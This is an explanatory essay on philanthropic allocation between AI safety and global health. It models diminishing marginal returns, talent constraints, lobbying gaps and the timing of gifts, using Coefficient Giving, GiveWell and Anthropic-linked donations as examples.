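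Another donor can therefore sometimes do more good than Coefficient Giving with the same amount. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The estimate is based on judgment, and Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting other donors, but the reasoning is plausible. The largest funder has already paid for most of the good projects it is able and willing to support, so some of the best remaining projects are ones it can't or won't fund.

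Having several funders also reduces the damage from one funder's mistakes. If three funders judge independently and each wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, fewer than 3% of good projects are rejected by all three. But harmful projects also get more chances. If each funder rejects 90% of them, about 27% still get support from at least one of the three. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that other funders may have had good reasons to turn a project down. Additional funders are most useful in areas such as ordinary research, where a failed project does little harm, and riskier in politics, where one clumsy campaign can hurt other groups' chances.

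Smaller funders fill some of the gaps. In 2025 Longview, which advises large donors, supported underfunded work such as American policy advocacy, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors to pay for AI safety work in Europe and Asia, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Tallinn's priorities include legal liability for AI developers and ways to switch AI systems off.

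Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. To protect its policy work from conflicts of interest, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. According to Manifund, these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If the companies do well, some of the money invested in AI safety will eventually pay for bed nets.

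Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, since individuals can give to lobbying groups and take political risks that a foundation can't. But donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may be reluctant to pay for campaigns to restrict the company, and they may prefer the kinds of technical research that Coefficient Giving already supports. In that case the field would have more money, but many of the projects that struggle to get funding now would still struggle.

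## Diminishing returns and the division of a budget

A donor with a few thousand dollars can give all of it to the field where the next dollar would do more good, because a gift that small barely changes either field. A donor with billions needs to split the money, because each billion given to the better field lowers the value of the next dollar there, and at some point the other field becomes the better choice.

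### The last dollar in each field

A budget does the most good when the last dollar given to each funded field does equal good. If the last dollar in one field does twice as much good as the last dollar in another, moving a dollar from the second field to the first increases the total good. This stays true until the last dollar does equal good in both fields or the second field has no money left.

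Open Philanthropy (2022), now Coefficient Giving, gave an example with two imaginary malaria charities. One hands out bed nets. Its first $10 million is worth 1,100x in the funder's units and its next $10 million is worth 1,000x, a small drop because the charity can repeat the same work in a place with slightly less malaria. The other looks for new treatments. Its first $10 million is worth 2,000x but its next $10 million only 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. A funder with $10 million should give all of it to research. With $30 million, it should give $10 million to research and $20 million to nets.

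Under this rule, some fields may get nothing. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with cancer in rich countries, which killed about 7,420. A season of preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child. A funder trying to save as many children as possible would start with malaria and move on to cancer only when the next dollar for malaria saved no more lives than a dollar for cancer. Oehlsen points out that no philanthropic organization is large enough to reach that point.

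Both examples compare options within health. Open Philanthropy declined to extend the method to fields as different as health and AI safety. In 2021, it limited its common scale to benefits for people in its global health and wellbeing portfolio. For farm animals and the far future, it used "worldview diversification", dividing money among several plausible views about what matters. A donor who follows this approach sets each field's share first and equalizes marginal value only within that share. The calculations below assume a donor willing to state a ratio between health and AI safety.

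### A model with two numbers for each field

A simple formula for marginal value is

m(x) = a·x^(−η),

where x is a field's yearly spending in billions of dollars and a is the value of the next dollar when spending is $1 billion. The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal value. When spending rises by 1%, the value of the next dollar falls by about η%. If spending doubles, the value falls by 16% when η is 0.25, by half when η is 1 and by 65% when η is 1.5.

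Suppose that both fields start at $1 billion a year. Health has a = 1 and η = 0.25, so the value of its next dollar falls slowly as spending grows. AI safety has a = 3 and η = 1.5, so its next dollar does three times as much good at the start, but that value falls fast. These values of a and η are invented. The table shows the best division of extra money, first with these numbers and then with η = 0.5 for AI safety.

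| η for AI safety | Extra money | To AI safety | To health | Value of the next dollar afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2 billion | $1.28 billion | $0.72 billion | 0.87 in both |
| 1.5 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | 0.58 in both |
| 0.5 | $2 billion | $2 billion | None | 1.73 in AI safety, 1 in health |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $9.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.92 in both |

In the second row, AI safety ends up with $3 billion, so its next dollar is worth 3 × 3^(−1.5), or about 0.58. Health ends up with $9 billion, so its next dollar is worth 9^(−0.25), which is also about 0.58.

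With η = 1.5, AI safety gets 64% of an extra $2 billion but 20% of an extra $10 billion. Health receives 91% of the additional $8 billion, even though AI safety began with a threefold lead. Lowering η to 0.5 raises AI safety's share of the $10 billion from 20% to 96%. Two donors who agree on the importance of both causes and on the value of the next dollar today can therefore still divide a large budget in nearly opposite ways.

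If a value of 1 in this example stands for GiveWell's 6x bar, health funding at $9 billion is worth about 3.5x, roughly GiveWell's rating for cash transfers. If cash transfers could absorb any amount at that value, AI safety funding would stop at about $3 billion and all further money would go to cash.

### What a wrong guess costs

The good done by the $10 billion is the area under the two curves, so the model also shows how much a donor loses by guessing η wrongly. If a donor gives AI safety $9.6 billion because they believe its η is 0.5, and the true figure is 1.5, the money does 44% less good than it could have. A donor who makes the opposite mistake loses 28%. A donor who can't tell which figure is right and gives $5 billion to each field loses about 10% in either case. An even split is therefore a fairly safe choice when η is uncertain, though it would do worse if the threefold lead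 were also wrong.

Small mistakes do much less harm because, near the best division, the next dollar is worth almost the same in both fields. The loss is roughly the amount misplaced times half the resulting difference in marginal value. In 2022, Open Philanthropy calculated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would lose about as much impact as wasting $5 million. A donor therefore needs to know whether η is closer to 0.5 or 1.5, but not its exact value.

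### How far a lead lasts

A useful shortcut shows how much a field can grow before it loses its lead. Suppose the next dollar in AI safety is worth R times as much as the next dollar in health. (R is a ratio here, unlike the R(b) that stood for room for more funding.) If AI safety's spending grows by a factor of g while health's stays fixed, the ratio falls from R to R·g^(−η). The lead is gone when that equals 1, which happens when

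g = R^(1/η).

| Starting lead | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 3 times | 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Each entry is the factor by which AI safety spending can grow before its lead over health disappears. A donor who thinks the next dollar for AI safety is worth ten times as much as the next dollar for health, and that η is 1.5, should give everything to AI safety until its spending has risen from $1 billion to $4.6 billion. If the lead is 1.1 and η is the same, another $66 million erases it. Steeply diminishing returns do not by themselves make health the better choice, because a large enough lead can last through a large increase in spending.

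These factors are too low if health spending is also growing, because its marginal value then falls too. In the example of the extra $10 billion, AI safety spending triples, whereas the rule that holds health spending fixed gives a factor of only 2.1.

The value of the next dollar falls as a field's total spending from all donors grows. A $10,000 gift adds 0.001% to a field that spends $1 billion, so even with an η of 3 it lowers the value of the next dollar by only 0.003%. Small donors can therefore ignore η and choose the field where the next dollar does more good, as long as they allow for money that others are about to give. An adviser who sends thousands of small donors to the same field has to account for η, as a large donor would.

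### What funders and researchers have assumed

The best-known estimate of η is 0.375, which Open Philanthropy used in 2021 to model GiveWell's opportunities. At that value, doubling the funding cuts the value of the next dollar by 23%. Open Philanthropy had no such estimate for research and advocacy, which depend more on people, and assumed that returns there tend to be closer to logarithmic.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion, although the second step costs twice as much. The value of the next dollar therefore halves with each doubling, which means η = 1.

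The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has given the main argument for this assumption. He starts with a single research problem of unknown difficulty and argues that the expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take $1 million, $10 million or $100 million to solve. If each doubling of the budget is about equally likely to solve it, each doubling has about the same expected benefit.

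A whole field can behave the same way. In his example, quoted under the forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. Solving the 50 easiest takes about 209 units. Doubling the effort solves only 13 more, and doubling it again solves another 14.

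*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the argument to lobbying and industrial innovation, where each problem is different from the last. He supports this with data on drug approvals, the fall in production costs as firms gain experience, and the history of research. This evidence makes η = 1 a reasonable starting point for AI safety research. But much of it comes from large industries that grew over decades, so it doesn't show what happens when a small field's budget triples in two years.

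Another way to arrive at a value of η is to ask how many opportunities there are at each level of quality. Suppose the amount of money that a field can spend at or above a value q is

E(q) = k·q^(−α).

This is a power law, in which weaker opportunities are much more common than strong ones. A reader of the forum post showed that if a funder starts with the best opportunities and works down, the value of the next dollar after spending E is (E/k)^(−1/α), so η = 1/α. Two estimates of room for more funding, each at a different bar, are therefore enough to calculate η.

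| η | Increase in total fundable work when the bar halves |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 535% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 59% |
| 3 | 26% |

Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, still preferred his own model for finding important breakthroughs. But he thought a power law might fit research funding, because a funder who advertises can find plenty of mediocre research to pay for. He also noted that if other donors have already funded the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may be about equally good, so the value of the next dollar would fall slowly at first.

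No single value of η can hold at every level of spending. When η is 1 or more, the formula gives infinite value to the first dollars in an empty field, so it makes sense only near a field's present size. Returns also can't stay nearly flat as spending keeps growing. Open Philanthropy calculated in 2021 that at GiveWell's cost per life saved, $20 billion to $35 billion a year would prevent all of the roughly five million annual deaths of young children. Long before spending reached that level, the remaining deaths would be much harder to prevent.

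### How a shortage of people changes η

The earlier formula for a field's output, M^0.3 × L^0.7, also gives a value for η. M is money spent on everything except people, and L is the number of suitable people. If L is fixed, the value of another dollar of M falls as M^(−0.7), so η is 0.7. If each 1% rise in M comes with s% more people, η is 0.7 × (1 − s), which is 0.35 when s = 0.5 and zero when the number of people grows as fast as money.

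The exponents are invented and the calculation leaves out salaries, but it shows how the talent constraint fits into the model. A shortage of people raises η, and new people lower it again if they are as good as the existing ones.

Open Philanthropy similarly said in 2022 that quadrupling its spending outside GiveWell within a year would probably require accepting much weaker grants, but that it might not have to lower its bar as much if it had a decade. Any estimate of η should therefore include how quickly the money would arrive.

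How quickly a funder's returns diminish also depends on how much other donors give. In 2023, Open Philanthropy explained that many other donors could fund GiveWell's best opportunities, so its own money paid for work on a flatter part of the curve. Suppose other donors give a field $300 million and a funder gives $100 million. If the funder doubles its gift, the field's total rises by only 25%, and with η at 0.375 the value of the next dollar falls by 8%. If the funder were the only donor, doubling its gift would lower that value by 23%. Coefficient Giving provides over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, so the value of its next dollar probably falls much faster as it increases its grants there than as it increases its grants to GiveWell.

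### Why health funding swings so much

The field with the flatter curve gets most of the extra money when budgets grow and takes most of the cuts when they shrink. If a funder raises its bar by 20%, spending falls by 39% in a field with η = 0.375 but by only 17% in one with η = 1. Spending falls more in the first field because a larger share of its grants lies just above the old bar.

Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell roughly fits this pattern. It gave $300 million in 2021 and tentatively planned $500 million for 2022, but its assets then fell by about 40% and it gave $350 million. The cut to the planned amount was smaller than the model alone would suggest because GiveWell had found more good opportunities than expected. In 2023 Open Philanthropy reduced its support to $100 million a year, before the surge of 2026. These changes don't mean that bed nets became more or less effective.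 A health charity that depends on such a funder needs reserves or multi-year commitments.

Expected future funding also affects when to give, because the rule applies across years as well as across fields. Coefficient Giving is spending more on health now partly because it expects saving a life to cost more once other donors arrive. If health funding grew tenfold within five years and η stayed at 0.375, the next dollar would do only 42% as much good as it does today. A donor who invested the dollar at 7% a year while waiting would still achieve only about 59% as much as by giving now. On this calculation, waiting could be better if the new donors never arrived.

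### What the two funders' numbers imply

Two pairs of figures are enough to calculate η:

η = ln(old value ÷ new value) ÷ ln(new spending ÷ old spending).

The table applies this to GiveWell's lower bar, with about $90 million in extra grants, and to the growth of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, with marginal value roughly unchanged. It also compares GiveWell's total grants in 2025 and 2026.

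| Comparison | Change in spending | Change in marginal value | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell in 2026, with and without the lower bar | Up 10% | Down 25% | About 3 |
| GiveWell, 2025 to 2026 | Up about 140% | Down 25% | About 0.33 |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, 2024 to 2025 | Up 250% | About none | About 0 |

Taken literally, the first and last rows would reverse what Open Philanthropy assumed. Returns would diminish very steeply in health delivery and not at all in AI safety. The two GiveWell rows differ by a factor of nine, although they use the same change in the bar. None of the three rows measures the slope of a fixed curve.

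The value of 3 covers only the extra grants that GiveWell expected to find within months of changing its bar. With η at 0.375, the lower bar should eventually more than double the work GiveWell can fund, adding about $1 billion instead of $90 million. GiveWell had little reason to look for programs at 6x or 7x while its bar was 8x, so its researchers probably knew of only a few. Similarly, by 2021 GiveWell had only recently begun to look seriously at programs between 8x and 10x, but according to Open Philanthropy it found about as much there as one would expect from a thorough search. The short-run figure therefore reflects how fast GiveWell can search as well as how many good programs exist.

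The comparison of 2025 with 2026 has the opposite problem. With its larger research staff, GiveWell could find more opportunities at every level of value. If it found twice as many, its spending grew only about 1.2-fold relative to the opportunities, and η is 1.6 instead of 0.33. We can't tell from this calculation which explanation is right. It is probably a coincidence that 0.33 is so close to Open Philanthropy's older estimate.

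New opportunities can appear quickly even when the bar stays the same. Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of opportunities at 8x or better in 2022, but within nine months raised its estimate to at least $600 million. An increase of 40% at a constant bar is large enough to hide the effect of diminishing returns.

The technical AI safety team had tripled in size. If the number of projects it could find at each level of value also tripled, its spending grew by only 17% relative to the number of projects. With a true η of 1.5, the value of its marginal grants would then have fallen by about 21%, a difference that a few people judging unfinished projects could easily miss. The near-zero figure is evidence that money and grantmakers together could do much more good than in 2024. It is weak evidence of what another $100 million would have done if the same staff had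 had to grant it.

Changes in a funder's bar are no better as a measure. Between July 2022 and late 2023, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for health and wellbeing from about 1,150x to slightly over 2,000x. Its assets were then about a third lower than at the end of 2021. If spending had fallen by a third and nothing else had changed, an η of 0.375 would have raised the bar by only 16%. But the funder also planned to give a smaller share to health, and it had found better opportunities in new areas such as air quality in South Asia. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving said that because it had found good grants in new areas, it did not have to lower its bar as much when its spending rose.

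A better estimate would hold the staff, the date and the list of projects fixed. A funder could take all the proposals it had received by one date, including those it had rejected, and add up how much it could spend on proposals that clear each of several bars. This would leave out projects that nobody had proposed, which may be the most important ones in AI safety, but it would be much more informative than comparing one year's spending with the next.

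### When one hire opens a new function

The model assumes that the value of each additional dollar falls smoothly, but a small organization spends its money in large increments. If a new employee costs $200,000, a gift of $150,000 may do little until someone provides the other $50,000. The next hire can also be worth more than the last one.

Suppose an organization has ten researchers who each spend a fifth of their time on administration. An eleventh researcher would add the equivalent of 0.8 of a full-time researcher. A first operations manager who took over all the administration would free up the equivalent of two full-time researchers, or two and a half times as much for a similar salary. A second operations manager would have little left to do, so the return on each added salary would rise with the first manager and then fall sharply.

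A well-run organization would have hired the operations manager sooner, but organizations with few staff often put off spending on management, marketing or fundraising because the benefits are uncertain and the main work is easier to justify. The assumption that managers always do the most valuable work first is therefore weakest for young organizations, including many in AI safety. A funder can learn more by asking whom such a group would hire next, and what that hire would make possible, than by fitting a curve to its budget.

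Costs that come in large units, such as salaries, matter less to a small donor than they seem to. If a charity hires someone each time it raises another $200,000, and a donor has no idea how close it is to the next hire, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-twenty chance of triggering that hire. Its expected value is the same as paying for a twentieth of an employee. This no longer holds if the donor knows that the charity will fall far short or that someone else will pay for the whole post.

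Large funders also face projects that must be funded in full or not at all. Choosing the project with the best value per dollar first can then leave money that only less valuable projects can use. Suppose a funder has $3 million left. One project costs $2 million and does 10 units of good per million, another costs $3 million and does 8 per million, and anything else does 3 per million. Funding the $2 million project first gives 20 units, plus 3 from the remaining million, for a total of 23. Funding the $3 million project gives 24. The difference is small and usually disappears if the funder can keep the extra million for next year.

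Small lumps largely average out across hundreds of organizations, so a smooth curve is a reasonable approximation, but a few lumps are too big to average out. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the alignment organization Resolution is 16% of $1 billion in annual spending, and finding a leader for an organization of that size could make the next $160 million worth more than the last. Hiring a grantmaker can have a similar effect, because money that would otherwise have sat unspent can then fund new projects.

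## Does the talent constraint favour giving to global health?

A donor who hears that AI safety is short of people may conclude that money should go to global health instead. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Extra money for AI safety cannot soon become good work, because too few people are able to do it.
2. Extra money for global health can soon become good work.
3. Money should go where its next dollar does more good.
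4. So the next dollar should go to global health.

The conclusion follows if another dollar for AI safety does no good. If the shortage of people only reduces the good that dollar does, the conclusion also depends on how much good it would have done without the shortage. In the earlier example of a talent-constrained organization, the next dollar does a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on another researcher would. If a dollar spent on the researcher would have done ten times as much good as a dollar spent on bed nets, the organization's next dollar still does twice as much good as a dollar spent on bed nets.

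### What money can do about a shortage of people

AI safety has recently taken in much more money than the argument would lead one to expect. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times its 2024 commitment. It has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, so that they can compete for staff.

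However, not all of the committed money is funding work yet. Some of these grants cover two or three years, and part of the money is for people the grantees have not yet hired. Coefficient Giving itself says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Whether money can soon become good work depends largely on what "soon" means. Two donors who agree on how long each step takes can still disagree if one is thinking of next spring and the other of 2031. Computing is available within weeks, but someone has to design the experiments and check the results. A higher salary can attract an engineer from a technology company within months. A fellowship takes more than a year to turn an applicant into a possible employee, and several more years may pass before that person can supervise others.

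Founders are harder to recruit with money. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Its examples include policy advice in neglected countries and better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI model should behave).

The way funders pay may contribute to the talent shortage. In notes for a talk, the head of Manifund (2025) complained that AI safety grants are slow and restrictive, and that funders base them on a project's costs instead of its value. A founder whose project costs $300,000 and produces $10 million of value gets $300,000. Someone with a well-paid job therefore has little financial reason to start such a project, and funders could change that by paying more for success.

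### Work that lacks money

Lobbying may need more money even while research is short of people. Unlike an ordinary charity, a group under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code can lobby without limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

According to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, the AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group registered to lobby spent $310,000. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the larger figure seems to be what 11 big technology companies spent on all their federal lobbying, presumably including subjects other than AI. The post also mentions a $20 million gift from Anthropic to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws. But OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million on lobbying, almost ten times as much as the largest registered safety group.

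A difference in spending doesn't prove that lobbying groups are funding-constrained, because they also need people. There is little evidence that people are available. One reader of the post had five or six years' experience of lobbying and good contacts in the British government, but had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous 6 to 12 months.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had trouble with both funding and staffing before it closed. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and preferring research, but it also blames the group's own hiring mistakes.

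Another reader objected that the legal form matters less than the kind of work, since several charities that campaign about AI risk are also short of money. They also warned that outsiders can't easily tell which lobbyists are good, because so much of their work is private. A donor who is right that lobbying needs money may therefore still not know whom to fund.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

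Contrary to the argument's assumption, the value of the next dollar seems to depend on which donor gives it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2, 2025), Coefficient Giving estimates that its recommendations to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants.

Suppose the shortage of people has cut the value of Good Ventures' next AI safety dollar to 40% of the value of a dollar given to global health. Good Ventures would then do more good by giving to health. An outside donor who can find AI safety grants twice as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant would do 80% as much good per dollar as in health, so health is still better. If the donor can find grants five times as good, they would do twice as much good per dollar as in health and should choose AI safety.

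Part of the difference comes from grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make. Policy groups also benefit more from donors who suit their political setting, such as European donors for a group that works on European law. Independent funders can also notice opportunities that the largest funder misses. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its support for technical research, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some.

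It also argues that AI safety as a whole has too little money, since philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change. This doesn't support the multiple, because a shortage across the whole field would make Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

Some groups want Good Ventures to provide no more than a certain share of their budget. If the limit is half, each dollar from someone else lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have spent it on something else. If the group's work is 1.5 times as good as that alternative, the outside dollar adds 1.5 directly and 0.5 by moving Good Ventures' dollar to a better use, for a total of 2. If the work is only as good as the alternative, moving Good Ventures' dollar adds nothing.

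The estimate is more than a year old. Coefficient Giving's commitments have roughly tripled since then, so it may have funded some of the best opportunities it used to turn down. The estimate also compares AI grants with other AI grants, so it doesn't show that either kind is better than buying bed nets.

### Health giving has to wait too

The claim that extra money for global health can soon be put to good use is more secure, although health giving also depends on scarce evaluators and on how much each country's health system can take on. GiveWell says that its team, its grantees and national health systems all need to prepare for larger sums.

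Coefficient Giving is looking for leaders in health, much as it is looking for founders in AI safety. In September 2026 it opened a program called Launchpad Funds, which will support new funds that each tackle one health or development problem under a single general manager. According to Coefficient Giving, a manager can get up to $10 million and up to two years to develop a plan, then $10 million to $50 million or more for up to three years of operation. It hopes each fund will eventually be able to use at least $100 million from other donors.

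If a new health fund has no manager yet, donors have good alternatives while they wait, such as another net campaign or cash transfers at 3x to 4x. AI safety has no standard purchase that keeps most of its value when skilled people run out. Computing comes closest, but using it takes researchers too. So the claim about health holds well for a few billion dollars a year but is much less certain for tens of billions.

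### Where AI safety starts from

In the earlier model, AI safety started with a tenfold lead over global health and stayed ahead until spending on it had more than quadrupled, even with sharply diminishing returns. Whether AI safety has such a lead depends on beliefs about AI risk that nobody can test directly.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and that another $1 billion of safety work lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000. The work would then avert 80,000 deaths in expectation at $12,500 each, about three times the cost per death averted in the Congolese net grant. If the same money lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, the cost per death averted is $1,250 and AI safety is the better choice. The two fields are equally cost-effective when the reduction is about 1 in 33,000.

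No experiment could distinguish these probabilities. Donors who also care about the people who will be born later if humanity survives will find AI safety far more valuable than the example suggests. Those who think extinction is very unlikely, or that safety research mainly helps companies build stronger AI, may consider the work nearly worthless or harmful.

The talent constraint also affects this calculation. If it means that the next billion dollars achieves only a fifth as much, the cost per death averted is five times as high. For a donor whose initial estimate was $1,250, the cost rises to $6,250, and global health becomes the better choice. For one whose initial estimate was $400, it rises to $2,000, and AI safety is still better. Both donors accept that AI safety is short of people, but only the first should switch to global health because of it.

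Some donors also reject the rule that money should always go where the next dollar does more good, at least between causes this different. If they first set aside a share for each cause, as Open Philanthropy did, a shortage of AI safety talent may change which AI grants they make without moving any of the AI share to global health.

### Giving before the new money arrives

A donor can also keep the money for now. The main argument against waiting is that new donors may soon fill the best gaps. Jeff Kaufman considered this in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), when Anthropic was still a private company. He has run a biosecurity project and usually gives away half his income, but he was thinking of giving some of his savings too.

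In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 he could move between years would raise the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year.

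If the value of the next dollar halves whenever funding doubles, a dollar does about nine times as much good this year as next. Giving now is still better even if the new donations are far from certain. If there is only a 20% chance that other donations rise tenfold, and they otherwise stay the same, a dollar given next year does on average 82% as much good as one given today, or 88% if it earns 7% in the meantime.

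The example assumes that the charity stays the same. A charity that is ten times larger next year might use $10 million as effectively as it uses $1 million now. Kaufman therefore thinks the most valuable early gifts help organizations prepare to use later ones.

Kaufman's readers were more skeptical about the new money. One guessed there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares, and only a 30% chance that it would by the end of 2028. It listed within a year. But the shares are not yet donations, and another reader pointed out that very few people under 40 have given away tens of millions of dollars after becoming rich.

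In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, advises donors with cash available to spend it faster. His advice applies to both health and AI safety, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. It matters most for work that the new donors will probably like. One of Kaufman's readers expected Anthropic's wealth to help research into how AI models work internally, but not campaigns to pause AI development. A gift to the research therefore does more good if it comes early, while the campaigns will probably still need money next year.

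### Saving until AI safety has more people

Saving looks more attractive if AI safety will soon have many more mentors, founders and grantmakers. Saved money earns a return and might later fund better work. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* also raises the possibility that donors could later put large sums into alignment research that scales easily. If AI agents could do reliable safety research, for example, a donor could buy more of it by paying for computing power. The post still argues that good opportunities exist now.

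But money for AI safety may lose its value if AI advances quickly. The table uses invented numbers to compare a dollar saved for four years with a dollar given today. It assumes that the number of suitable people doubles in that time, that savings earn 7% a year, and that the value of an extra dollar halves when spending per suitable person doubles. The last two columns add a yearly chance that AI advances so far that more safety money no longer helps.

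| Other donors' AI safety spending after four years | No chance of being too late | 10% chance each year | 25% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Doubled | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Quadrupled | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A number above 1 means saving does more good than giving today. Saving is clearly better only if other donors hold back and there is plenty of time. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, so the scenario in the first row looks unlikely. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more to an organization today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

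A belief in fast progress counts against saving for health too, since a much richer world may need less health giving.

Donors who save may also never give the money away. In the Asterisk discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich worried that wealth advisers encourage new donors to put their money in donor-advised funds until they have a strategy, which may take a lifetime. He suggested that anyone who uses such a fund commit to paying out 10% or 20% a year. Donors can also avoid this risk by pledging money to an organization and paying it as new staff arrive, which lets the organization recruit with some confidence.

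### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which made grants for the owners of the failed cryptocurrency exchange, is the main example of the risk of expanding a field on money it expects but doesn't have. When the grants stopped in 2022, the people they had drawn into AI safety had to compete for other funders' money.

One of Kaufman's readers argued that the fraud at FTX was unusual, but that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail. The reader thought people who planned around FTX's money should have allowed for the risk of failure.

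Suppose an AI safety group receives a one-time gift of $1 million and hires five people at $200,000 each, expecting new donors to pay them from the second year. If the donors don't appear, the group has to dismiss all five after a year or take money from its other work. It could instead have used the gift to employ two people for two and a half years. It would have grown more slowly but had much more time to find other funding.

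Anthropic is in a much stronger position than FTX was. It had $16.3 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), and its share price is public. But the founders' pledges are revocable, and technology shares have been falling. When Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq was down more than 11% since early October. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall.

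Global health and AI safety funding both depend to some extent on AI shares. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) points out that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are now exposed to the same volatile source of money. A crash in AI shares could therefore cut both fields' budgets in the same year.

If a donor withdrew, the damage would probably last longer in AI safety than in global health. Bed nets already delivered would keep protecting children, although a clinic that had hired nurses would be in trouble. A researcher who left another career for a two-year grant may have to start again.

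None of this makes Kaufman's advice wrong, because he proposed giving money he already had. The risk arises when the recipient spends an early gift as if larger ones were certain to follow. An early donor can reduce this risk by paying for several years at once, or by adding a reserve that the charity may use only if other funding falls.

### Three donors

The size of a gift determines whether a donor has to consider diminishing returns. The table assumes that AI safety funders spend $1.85 billion a year, as Manifund's list suggests, and that GiveWell directs $1 billion. It uses η = 1 for AI safety and 0.375 for GiveWell.

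| Yearly gift | Fall in the value of the next AI safety dollar | Fall in the value of GiveWell's next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0002% |
| $1 million | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| $1 billion | 35% | 23% |

A donor giving $5,000 through a fund needs no expertise, because the fund's staff choose the grants. At GiveWell, the donor should expect the money to do about as much good as the 6x bar implies. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion might displace smaller donations, since it is about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in all of 2026. In a discussion of *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), one reader suggested that other donors could give elsewhere this year and return when GiveWell needed them. Another replied that GiveWell's total isn't fixed and could grow with more donations. The second argument is better, because GiveWell lowers its bar or plans more grants when it expects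 more money. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* likewise advises people who give thousands of dollars to carry on as before.

A donor considering an AI safety fund needs to know whether it is short of money or of staff. If it has a large unspent balance and two overworked grantmakers, the $5,000 will sit in an account. If it is turning away good applicants for lack of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund was in 2023, the gift will soon pay for a few weeks of somebody's work. Coefficient Giving offers tailored advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, so a small donor can't count on grants two to five times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. Once the donor has found a fund in each field that can use the money promptly, the choice depends almost entirely on how much good they think each kind of work does.

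**$1 million and expert knowledge of AI policy.** For this donor, the talent constraint is a reason to choose AI safety, because the donor is one of the scarce people. Someone who knows which lobbyists are competent can fund groups that a foundation may not be allowed to support or may have no time to investigate. Such a gift displaces little other funding if no large funder would have paid. If the donor gave $1 million to a well-known research organization instead, Coefficient Giving might reduce its next grant to that organization. The donor's knowledge of AI policy would add nothing to a gift through GiveWell.

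The tax rules partly offset this advantage. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* gives the example of an American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity. The first $25,000 is not deductible, and the rest saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A lobbying group would receive only $658,750 for the same cost, so each dollar given to it has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charity. This ratio is the same whether the charity studies AI or distributes bednets.

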